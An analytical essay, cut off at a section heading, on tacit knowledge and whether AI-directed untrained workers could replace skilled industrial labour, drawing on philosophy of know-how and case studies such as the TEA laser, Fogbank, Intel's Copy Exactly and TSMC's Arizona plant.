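# Tacit knowledge and the limits of AI direction of human labour in physical industry

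## The proposal to replace skilled workers with directed ones

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how. An experienced machinist can hear that a cutting tool is about to fail but would struggle to describe the sound. Skilled labour here means work that people can normally do to standard only after months or years of training and practice. In physical industry, such labour appears to depend on a good deal of tacit knowledge. For a long time the subject interested mainly philosophers, sociologists of science and people who run apprenticeships.

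Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the proposal. If AI systems match people at thinking long before robots match them at handling objects, people would for a time be the cheapest manual labour an AI could direct. A great deal would then depend on how much those workers needed to know.

Suppose a woman who has never welded has to join two steel plates at a right angle. She wears an earpiece and a helmet with a camera, through which an AI watches her work. The AI has everything ever recorded about welding, including handbooks, manufacturers' tables, and thousands of hours of video of good and bad welders. If she does what it tells her, will she produce a sound joint?

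She is a directed worker, a person without training in a job who does it by following an AI's instructions as the work proceeds. The AI in the example has full informational knowledge, which means every fact, rule and procedure bearing on the job that anyone could state or record. This assumption is generous, but it separates two questions that people often confuse, whether an AI could acquire all the information and whether the information would be enough.

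### Shulman's interview and its successors

The proposal in this form comes from Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether existing robots had the dexterity for the physical labour an advanced AI might need. Shulman partly conceded the point, since manufacturers were making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and replacements for hands were probably scarcer than for any other part of the body, but he noted that people already have billions of hands. He pictured a worker with no training in the field wearing "a smartphone on a headset", through which an AI sees, hears and talks, coaching the worker's movements better than any human could. He thought somebody on very low wages could become highly productive by "just being the hands for an AI".

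Shulman argued that most of the wages paid to skilled workers are for human capital and education, because even in an advanced factory a worker spends a limited part of the day on hand movements and is often looking at things or deciding what to change. Once AI can do the looking and deciding cheaply, the hands become the valuable part of the worker. He estimated roughly that if hand movements make up about 10% of the work people now do, moving people from offices into manual jobs could expand manual labour about tenfold within a rich country. Raising the typical worker worldwide to rich-country productivity might bring a gain of five to ten times, "on a naive view" that ignores the time it takes to build the tools. The arrangement would last only until these workers had built enough robots that their own hands were no longer needed.

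These are round figures from a conversation, and the tenfold one is conditional. The time a worker's hands spend moving is also a poor measure of how much skill the movement takes; a surgeon may spend most of the working week not cutting. Human capital, the economist's term for whatever people have learned that makes them productive, includes manual skill. If part of a welder's wage is for holding the torch steady, an AI that takes over all the looking and deciding has not replaced that part. Shulman partly allows for this, adding that virtual and augmented reality could help people get better at the movements. But that is a claim that training could be faster, which is weaker than the claim that nobody needs training.

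Shulman applied the idea to chip factories in a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He thinks a shortage of skills, not of workers, slows their expansion. Others have built on the idea. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) makes "AI-directed human labour" the first of three stages in a very rapid growth of physical industry, followed by autonomous robot factories and then nanotechnology. Tom Davidson keeps the same order in a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI risk, treats directed labour as a milestone on the way to what she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans died. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until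 AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, accepts that people with cameras and earpieces could in theory keep an AI-run society going, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of them, while she suggests a thousand.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have argued for eighty years about whether information could ever amount to skill. Gilbert Ryle began the modern dispute with a 1946 paper and *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and he attacked the "intellectualist legend" that knowing how is a form of knowing that. His most famous argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is a regress. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly, so if doing anything intelligently required first considering a proposition intelligently, nobody could ever begin.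 Carl Ginet replied that people routinely act on knowledge without considering it. Someone leaving a room, for example, turns the knob and pushes without thinking that this will open the door.

That answer suits a person who already has the habit. The directed worker lacks it, and the legend is almost literally true of her, since the AI considers the propositions and she acts on them one at a time. A variant of the regress, which Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll, therefore has more force in her case. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion, yet cannot see why anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, and still does not see it. More truths of the same sort will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to apply them. The same problem arises with an instruction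 such as "Keep the torch at the same angle." The worker can understand it perfectly and still fail to do it, and a further sentence about how to keep the angle gives her one more instruction to carry out. The instructions eventually have to end in a movement she can make without being told how.

Ryle drew a moral for teaching. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", he wrote, and he thought of inculcation as gradual.

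Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name and its slogan, "we can know more than we can tell". His bicycle example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a helpful one here because the part that cyclists cannot tell has a formula. A rider who begins to tip steers towards the side of the fall, and the turn has to be sharp enough to bring the bicycle back up. For a small angle of lean θ, at speed v and under gravity g, a turn of radius r balances the lean when

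1/r ≈ gθ/v²

so that at half the speed the rider needs a turn four times as sharp. Nobody learns to ride by learning this. The rule is correct, anyone can write it down, and a beginner who tried to apply it would be on the ground before finishing the sum.

Half a century later, Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived the view that Ryle attacked, arguing in *Knowing How* that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their analysis of the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". On their analysis, the sentence is true if and only if, for some contextually relevant way w, Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle and entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

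The encyclopedia's swimming example shows why that last clause matters. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil that she could swim that way too. She believes it and now knows, of a certain way to swim, that it is a way for her to swim, but she may still drown if somebody throws her into the pool. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same observation about knowing that one should kick the ball a certain way to score. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil knows the right proposition in the wrong mode, because she knows it by observation and swimmers know it practically. John Koethe worries that the word "practical" already assumes the know-how that needs explaining. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that no appeal to such modes closes the gap between knowing the proposition and having the skill.

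The proposal can be assessed without settling this dispute, since both sides agree about the pool example. Two refinements from the intellectualist side are useful whichever side is right. Jason Stanley later pointed to an ambiguity in "could". "That is how you could swim" may describe what the pupil can do with her body as it is today, or what she could do after training. The proposal to replace skilled workers needs the first reading. Carlotta Pavese models a practical way of thinking on a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular system can already execute. An AI directing a novice has to break the task down in the same way, into operations the novice's body can already execute. "Turn the left dial to eighteen" is an operation almost any adult can execute, but "Hold the tip a centimetre off the plate and move it along at a constant speed"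 probably is not, and it is hard to see what smaller operations it would break into.

Stanley and Williamson also allow that a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she cannot perform herself, though other philosophers insist that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, an AI with no hands might know how to weld in the full philosophical sense and still be unable to join two plates.

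### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks "tacit knowledge" covers three different things that people have confused because they feel alike. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates them by what prevents people from putting them into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he admits that his own earlier writings mixed them up.

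Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, for reasons Collins does not consider deep. They may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not mention something because they don't realise the learner needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Full informational knowledge removes this kind of tacit knowledge for the AI, which by stipulation holds whatever anybody could have stated. The worker still lacks that knowledge, and the AI has to work out which of its many facts this particular novice is missing and convey them through one earpiece. Mismatched saliences can therefore recur between the AI and the novice.

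Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in a trained body, such as balance or the feel of a tool. Collins believes that science could in principle make all of it explicit, and he uses the example of cycling on the Moon to argue that what people cannot put into words depends on accidents of the human body. Lunar gravity is about a sixth of Earth's, so an unsteered bicycle would tip roughly two and a half times more slowly, and in weak enough gravity a rider would have time to follow the steering rule from Polanyi's bicycle example like a recipe. An AI with full informational knowledge might therefore have a complete account of how a good welder's hand works, including every force and angle, but a novice directed by that AI would still lack the welder's trained hand.

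People acquire collective tacit knowledge by taking part in a social group and its practices. Collins argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the society that eats the bread. He says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there, though he grants that some genius might explain the social realm tomorrow. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) describes the picture behind this claim, in which brains in a society connect much as neurones do within a single brain, and the individual lives off the whole as a parasite.

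Scholars disagree about whether full informational knowledge would include that. If Collins is right, it would not, since nobody could state or record what the baker's judgement draws on, and an AI would have to acquire it by taking part, as people do. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, objects that the kind of evidence Collins relies on shows only that people interact, not that a group possesses knowledge beyond that of its members. On Turner's view, a system that learned from enough of those interactions might pick up whatever the members have. Both works predate large language models, which learn from much of what a society has written, and whether reading on that scale counts as taking part remains open. The directed worker has some of this social knowledge too. She grew up among people and understands what "tidy" means and when a shout across the shop floor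 matters, although she has never been part of the trade.

Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge (relational, somatic and collective) usually occur together, so nobody can sort whole occupations by kind. He adds that until someone makes relational knowledge explicit, it looks and feels just like the other two, and a learner has to get it by spending time with the person who has it. A foreman's report that no one can learn the job from a book is therefore weaker evidence that the job depends on bodily skill, since the book may just leave out something that could be written down.

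### The argument in four premises

As an argument, the case for directed labour needs four premises.

1. The AI has the information that skilled workers use in the job (the information premise).
2. The AI can perceive the work and give instructions in time for the worker to use them (the guidance premise).
3. The worker's body can carry out those instructions without long practice (the body premise).
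4. Engineers can design away whatever skilled work remains, or a few skilled people can do it (the remainder premise).

If all of them hold, untrained people under an AI's direction can do what a skilled workforce now does.

The information, guidance and body premises apply separately to each task in a job. For each task, the worker needs the information, needs it soon enough, and needs to be able to act on it. The remainder premise covers the tasks that fail any of these conditions. Showing that a novice cannot physically do one task therefore adds to the remainder but does not refute the proposal. The proposal fails for an industry when the remainder is more than redesign and a small skilled staff can handle, so it matters how many skilled workers count as "a few". One skilled welder for every fifty directed workers would transform a shipyard's hiring, while one for every two would only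 save it some wages.

"Long practice" is also vague, and no sharp cutoff would work. A worker who needs an afternoon to get the feel of a tool still counts as a directed worker, but one who needs two years is an apprentice, even if the teacher is an AI.

Writers on the subject have given some premises more attention than others. In his debate with Cotra, Lee doubts the information premise because thousands of people in Taiwan's chip plants know which settings a specific machine needs, and an AI may not. Davidson and Hadshar write that AI-directed labour "only requires advances in cognitive capabilities", which takes the body premise more or less for granted, though they add that the speed of any rollout would depend on human adaptability. Shulman's observation that hand movements take up little of the working day fits the remainder premise better than the body premise. If the skilled movements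 in a job take up only a small part of the shift, one person with skilled hands might go from bench to bench and serve many people who lack that skill.

### Dividing a weld

The woman at the bench uses a type of welding machine common in fabrication shops. A motor feeds wire through a torch she holds, an electric arc melts the wire and the edges of the plates together, and gas from the torch keeps air away from the molten metal. Her work consists of choosing the settings, following a sequence, judging the molten pool and keeping her hand steady.

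The settings are the easiest part to hand over to the AI. Before she strikes an arc, somebody has to choose the wire, gas, voltage and wire feed speed. The right values depend mainly on the metal, its thickness and the position of the joint. Manufacturers print tables of them, and factories write them into formal welding procedures. Nothing is moving yet, so the AI has time to read the dials through her camera and correct her. This part tests little besides the information premise. If it goes wrong, the likely cause is relational, some fact that nobody passed on. Perhaps the machine runs hotter than its dial indicates, and the man who used it for nine years always turned it down a notch.

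Sequence is nearly as easy to teach by instruction. She has to clean the edges, clamp the plates square, fix them with a few short tack welds and then lay the full welds in a sensible order, because hot metal shrinks as it cools and pulls the plates out of line. An AI with the information can plan this and speak each step. It also has to notice when the plates have moved and change the plan, which depends on the guidance premise, but it has comfortable time to respond. The remainder premise clearly applies too. An engineer who designs a fixture that holds the plates in only one position removes most of the skill of setting them up, for every worker who uses it.

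Once the arc is lit, there is less time for instruction. A welder listens to the arc and watches the pool of molten metal just behind or beneath it, noting the pool's width, the shape of its front edge and how it spreads into both plates. From these signs the welder judges whether the metal is fusing properly or is about to burn through, and changes speed or angle. A trained welder does this without waiting for instructions. Directing a worker is hardest at this stage because the camera has to pick out the pool beside a blinding arc, the AI has to interpret the image, and the worker has to hear the instruction and move before the pool changes again.

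Judging the weld pool also depends on knowing what counts as good enough, the same problem Collins's baker faces. Written codes set limits on many visible faults, and an AI would know them all. But shops still differ over which blemishes on a farm gate need grinding out and which on a pressure vessel mean starting again. Whether an AI could learn this kind of collective tacit knowledge from records alone is disputed.

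She must also hold the torch at a steady distance and angle and move it along the joint at an even speed, while looking through dark glass, wearing heavy gloves, and perhaps kneeling or reaching overhead. This tests the body premise. The AI can measure her wobble more exactly than any instructor and tell her to slow down, and she may agree. But if her hand does not yet do what she intends, the remaining options are practice, a motorised carriage that carries the torch along a rail, or having a skilled welder do the run.

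The four parts also depend on one another. An unsteady hand matters less when the plates fit tightly and the machine's settings tolerate error, but a gap of a few millimetres between the plates can mean that a joint a beginner could have welded needs an expert. An experiment that gives novices clean, clamped plates and a machine already set would therefore test the body premise under the easiest conditions, whereas repairing a rusted bracket in the corner of a ship's hull is closer to the worst case.

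## Cases in which written instructions did or did not transfer a technology

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee supports his doubt about the information premise with a thought experiment. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories (fabs).

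On his account, the survivors would lack process knowledge, the knowledge of how to make a product reliably that is held in a plant's staff, settings and routines. The machine settings known only to workers in Taiwan are an odd example for his purpose, because a worker could write them down and an AI with full informational knowledge would have them. But the disappearance also removes the manual skill of the technicians who service the machines, which would be much harder to write down. The same is true of the working organisation, in which thousands of people already know their part of the job and whom to call when a pump fails at night.

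Lee admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, and nobody can run his experiment. Real transfers of technology are the nearest substitute. When one fails, the missing element may be a fact that nobody had stated, a worker with trained hands, or a working organisation. Only the last two count against an AI with full informational knowledge. A missing fact shows that the existing documents lack some of that knowledge. Cotra replies to this separate objection that AI systems could train on the work itself or find things out by experiment.

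### Facts that the documents left out

The best-known case is the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser, a small carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere. At such pressures electricity tends to jump through a gas as a single arc, but a laser needs an even discharge. The Canadians fired the current across the tube, at right angles to the beam, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The laser cost roughly £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days.

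Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building the TEA laser spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and he interviewed their members about where they had learned to do it. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The case suited his purpose because the laser either worked or didn't, which made success easy to judge.

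Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, four of which involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long period.

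Some of the gaps in the written sources were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who received visitors withheld information more politely. They answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors didn't learn what they didn't know to ask about. This is ordinary secrecy, and it would not be an obstacle to anyone with full informational knowledge.

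In other cases the source laboratories did not know what mattered either. In an interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes people who worked from a circuit diagram. They naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead from it to the top electrode. The diagram was correct and the laser did not work, because the lead was too long. Any wire has some inductance, which opposes changes in the current through it, and a capacitor C discharges through an inductance L in a time proportional to

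√(LC)

so that four times the inductance makes the pulse twice as long. A laser that depends on very short pulses cannot tolerate much of that. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame. They could build the same frame without knowing what it was for.

Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

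The facts about the inductance and the banister rail can each be stated in a sentence, so this part of the TEA laser's history is not evidence that an AI with full informational knowledge would fail. Collins also found that every laboratory that successfully taught another had built a working laser itself, and he twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. This looks worse for an AI that has only read about lasers, since it is in much the same position. But in 1971 the particulars probably left out things like inductance, whose importance even the builders often missed, so we can't infer from these failures how someone who had all the particulars would have done.

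Collins's laser study hardly tests manual skill. The builders were experimental physicists, who presumably already knew how to machine metal and handle high voltages, unlike a novice taking instructions through an earpiece. Some of the failures cannot be traced to a cause. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Collins also warned that he had picked a field unusually suited to his argument, because it was new and much of its unspoken knowledge was embodied in visible pieces of equipment.

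He noticed that the literature was improving. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Members of an American university laboratory who set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor (Q) of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western laboratories spent some years trying to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russians. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

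### Fogbank

The United States government has had a similar problem with Fogbank, a material it made for some of its nuclear warheads. Fogbank's composition and purpose are classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it for a programme that began in 2000 to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The factory closed in the 1990s and was later dismantled, except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

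NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and develop an easier material as a fallback. The new plant opened about a year late. NNSA stopped the pilot work in 2003 for lack of money, resumed it in 2004 and never did as much as it had intended. It dropped the fallback early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

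The delay cost $69 million, but only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for the alternative material, and $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, including the cost of maintaining its technicians' skills. Writers sometimes treat the full $69 million as the cost of forgotten knowledge.

NNSA has denied that it forgot anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blames the difficulty of building any complex production line from nothing, though it concedes that the retirements made this harder. It also claims that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. In a separate post, the Center argues that the auditors found bad management, not a loss of technical expertise.

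The dates partly support that argument. NNSA had allowed two years to perfect the process once it had a plant. The plant opened in about the spring of 2006, and by NNSA's account it was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008. So the relearning took roughly as long as planned, and the programme was late mainly because the building was late. GAO also noted that the two delays matched almost exactly. A dispute over safety rules helped to delay the building, and an AI with a complete recipe would not have settled it.

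But there was also a technical problem, which Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's note on a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, attributes to an impurity. Historic Mysteries, a popular website and a weak source, gives a fuller account, in which modern cleaning removed something that the original product had needed, although its makers had not realised this. If that is right, better records of what people knew in the 1980s would not have been enough, because they would not have included this requirement.

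The Fogbank case shows that "full informational knowledge" is ambiguous. Someone could have measured and recorded the impurity, even though nobody could have said what it did. If full informational knowledge includes facts that people could have recorded but didn't, the AI would know the impurity was there, and Fogbank is mostly a case of missing information and a dismantled organisation. If it includes only what people knew, the AI would have made the same bad batches. The public accounts don't describe the work in enough detail to show whether manual skill mattered, although GAO reports that NNSA learned in the pilot plant that certain techniques greatly affected quality.

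### Copying a process without understanding it

Intel, the American chipmaker, has a method that can transfer a manufacturing process to another factory even when nobody can say which details matter. In the 1980s, its factories' yields (the proportion of chips that work) fell each time the company moved a new technology or product into them, then slowly recovered. Staff called this pattern the "Intel U" after its shape on a graph. With one generation of chips, a new factory took about a year to match the yields of the development line.

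Under the traditional approach, engineers moving a process to another factory could improve it along the way, for example by choosing a newer machine or adjusting a recipe to suit the local factory. Copy Exactly, the method that replaced it, required them to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Intel (1998) explains in its technical journal how engineers checked the copy at four levels.

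1. They matched the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures.
2. They compared the result of each process step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They compared test structures that depend on several steps together.
4. They compared the finished product.

If a measurement differed at any level, Intel required engineers to find the cause. They could not compensate by adjusting something else, because that might disturb a third thing that nobody was measuring. When one engineer asked whether a different pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line would be acceptable if the pressure was the same, Intel's answer to everyone was no.

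Intel reported that two new factories matched the yields of the development line, and that new factories for the next generations of chips routinely did so from the first test wafer. Copying also made faults easier to find. When one factory had a subtle problem with very fine metal lines, engineers only had to look for places where the copy was imperfect. They found the cause, a typing error in a recipe, within a week. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

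Many of Intel's engineers disliked the method. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by STVP, a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, an Intel speaker recalls being asked whether the 21 people at the meeting would get to vote on it. He told them they would, but that he had 22 votes. He compares the result to McDonald's French fries, which taste the same everywhere, and admits that the method "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to adjust the settings locally.

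The comparison between the old method and the new one is more useful as evidence about tacit knowledge than the yields themselves. New factories had new staff under both methods, so if the Intel U had come mainly from inexperience, copying the pipework should not have removed it. More likely, engineers kept changing things whose importance nobody had recognised, which would mean that most of the U came from missing facts. This inference is weakened because Intel copied more than equipment. It shared training methods and operating documents between sites, and a plant manager quoted by the blogger Kevin Meyer says the method also covers "what the human being does" at the machine. Meyer meant the quotation as a criticism, since he thinks this turns workers into zombies, but it also describes directed labour quite well. All the figures come from Intel, which had reason to present them favourably.

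The method also depends on a working original to copy. Engineers from both factories audited each other's lines, joint teams managed the process, and every site had to adopt improvements at the same time. A fab of the time had 300 to 500 operational steps and typically needed about a thousand direct staff. The transfers therefore always had an existing organisation and people who understood the first line. When the battery maker A123 Systems used the same approach to move production from South Korea to the United States, it brought a team of South Korean engineers who knew the process, according to the *Copy Exactly!* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

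TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production there in 2024. In July 2023 it told investors that production would slip to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory. It was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local ones. Volume production began at the end of 2024, and in January 2025 the company said that yields were comparable with those of its plants in Taiwan.

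In Cotra and Lee, Lee suggests that the main obstacle to making more chips in America may be the difficulty of transferring what the Taiwanese experts know. TSMC's Arizona plant gives this some support, since the company owned every document about its own process and still flew in people from Taiwan. Yet by the company's account, the plant matched Taiwanese yields almost as soon as it was in volume production. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the knowledge takes decades to rebuild, although the experts were still available to help. Because documents, machines and people all moved together, the case cannot show which of them the plant could have done without. TSMC complained of a shortage of workers to install equipment, a job that needs both factual knowledge and manual skill, and a technician from Taiwan brings both. An experiment to separate the two would give local installers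 all the documents and a video link to Taiwan, and keep the technicians at home.

### What a second shift inherited

A car factory comes closer to separating them. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed the defects in cars at one assembly plant from the start of a production year. "Learning by doing" is the economists' name for the way that production improves as a plant makes more of something. The usual model is a power law, in which the number of defects per car, D, falls with the number of cars already built, N:

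D = A × N^(−b)

Here A sets the starting level and b the speed of learning. If b were 0.3, each doubling of the number of cars built would remove about a fifth of the remaining defects.

The formula does not show whether the learning is kept in the workers, who get better at their jobs, or in the plant, where somebody changes the fixture or the instructions each time a worker reports that a part catches on its neighbour, and the next worker never meets the problem. The economists could test this because the plant started with one shift and added a second some weeks later. If the learning had stayed with the first shift's workers, the second shift should have begun with as many defects as the first had made at the start. Instead, it quickly matched the level that the first shift had reached by then. Levitt, List and Syverson concluded that most of the learning had passed into the plant's equipment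 and organisation.

This is the most encouraging of the industrial cases for the proposal to replace skilled workers. The second shift lacked only practice on these cars, and it lost very little. But the conditions were favourable. Engineers design assembly-line jobs to be short and repetitive so that a new worker can learn one quickly, while a welder repairing a ship has no such help. The second shift also joined a running organisation, with supervisors and engineers in place and the first shift still coming to work every day. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the worker's practice from that of everything else fairly well, but it doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of organisation. A plant that had lost its first shift, supervisors and engineers would be a more relevant test for Lee's thought experiment.

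### Technical books in Meiji Japan

The strongest evidence in favour of written instructions, which have mostly looked inadequate so far, comes from Japan after 1868, when the Meiji government set out to catch up with Western industry. According to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), in under fifteen years Japan went from exporting mainly unprocessed primary products to specialising in exporting manufactures.

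Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, attribute much of this to books. They tested whether a country needed codified (written) technical knowledge in its own language before it could absorb the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. They counted technical books by language and used the text of British patents to judge which industries had most to gain from the new methods. They then looked at comparative advantage, which is reflected in the goods a country exports relatively more of than others do.

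Comparative advantage moved towards the industries with most to gain from codified technical knowledge only in countries and colonies that had access to it. Japan is a sharper test because it went from lacking that access to having it. Its government paid for a huge translation programme, for which translators had to invent many of the Japanese words. Juhász and colleagues find that the pattern appeared in Japan only after the government had codified vast amounts of technical knowledge. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that productivity grew faster in the industries that could benefit from Western knowledge only once Japan had codified as much of it as was available in Germany in 1870.

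At the same time, Japan also hired foreign engineers, bought foreign machines and sent students abroad, all of which can carry skills that no book contains. The timing and the comparison between industries are evidence against these being the whole explanation. General modernisation would be expected to help industries with little to learn from British patents as well, and to begin before the translations were ready. Other countries could also hire foreigners and buy machines. Still, the foreigners may have been most useful in the industries where there was most to learn, and a country-wide comparison cannot rule that out.

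Juhász and colleagues claim at most that codified knowledge was necessary, not that it was sufficient. Their finding is easier to reconcile with Collins's laser study than it first appears. Collins's physicists shared a language and a scientific education with the people they were copying, so they already had the kind of knowledge Japan lacked in 1868 and still needed only the unwritten part. Japan initially lacked facts that had been written down elsewhere but that few Japanese could read. Once they could read them, Japan gained enough trained workers and working organisations within a couple of decades for its exports to change.

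That is good evidence that written information helps people who then spend years learning a trade. It is much weaker evidence about directed workers, because someone reading a translated manual on spinning cotton did not have to produce good thread right away. The technologies also tolerated more error than Intel's. A cotton mill can sell its cloth even if it runs badly, but a single broken layer makes a chip unusable.

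### How long the restart would take

These cases make Lee's estimate of decades easier to examine. A long process is very sensitive to small gaps in its documentation. Suppose a chip needs 400 steps and the surviving documents describe 99% of them correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given step is right is 0.99, and the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^400 ≈ 0.02

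or about one in fifty. With documents that are 99.9% correct it rises to about two in three. Four wrong steps out of 400 could leave the survivors with no working chips at all and a strong impression that nobody can learn chipmaking from books, even though each of the four corrections would fit on a card.

Finding faults is easier in a real factory, because engineers can measure a wafer after each step and narrow down where it went wrong. The second of Intel's four levels is for this. But the steps interact, and some variables that seemed negligible turned out to matter a great deal. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had catastrophic effects. Fogbank, the case most like Lee's, is a single material, and relearning how to make it took about two years after the new plant opened. A restarted chip industry would face many such problems, in its suppliers' factories as well as its own. Survivors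 could work on many of them in parallel, so the total time could be much less than the sum, but production would have to wait until the last one was solved. A restart could take decades on this evidence, though no case here comes close to demonstrating it.

An AI with full informational knowledge would have the four corrections from the start. It would also inherit the machines, and Copy Exactly and the car plant both suggest that much of what a factory has learned is in its equipment and settings. But the technicians would still be gone, and somebody would have to open the machines, clean them, replace worn parts and reassemble them without contaminating anything. TSMC's delay in Arizona began with a shortage of people who could install such machines.

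## How an AI could acquire knowledge that nobody has written down

So far we have assumed that the AI has full informational knowledge. A real system would have to acquire it, and much of what loom technicians and machinists know has never been written down.

In Cotra and Lee, Cotra gives two replies to Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers. She expects that developers will already have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese workers' jobs, because automating those jobs is profitable. The training would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. She also thinks AI systems may become so good at learning that they could manage without such training. They would read the textbooks on an unfamiliar task, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

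The commercial reply only covers tasks that somebody can profit from automating. Lee was unsure that even a chip factory qualifies. He guessed that machines already do most of the routine work there and that people stay largely to fix the machines, so replacing those people would save wages without making the factory much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity. Clara Collier, their interviewer, then asked about the many components further up the supply chain, where the incentive to automate is weaker. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robotics. Programmers wrote special programs for arithmetic and chess, but later systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a very broad mix of material. She thinks AI will learn physical tasks the same way. Her case for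 obscure trades therefore depends on AI becoming a good learner in general.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI that could do every remote job would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, and that a system with those skills could also operate machinery. Binder acknowledges that no such AI exists yet. His argument is also about the ability to learn, so even a very capable AI would need time to learn the work of a particular foundry, and someone would have to pay for the castings it spoiled while learning.

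Less knowledge may also be missing from the record than the objection implies. AI systems train on text and video that include repair forums, trade-school lectures and many hours of people filming themselves at lathes. A machinist who writes nothing down at work may still explain his work online. Tests of AI systems on machining give some evidence of how much they learn from such sources.

### Filming people at work

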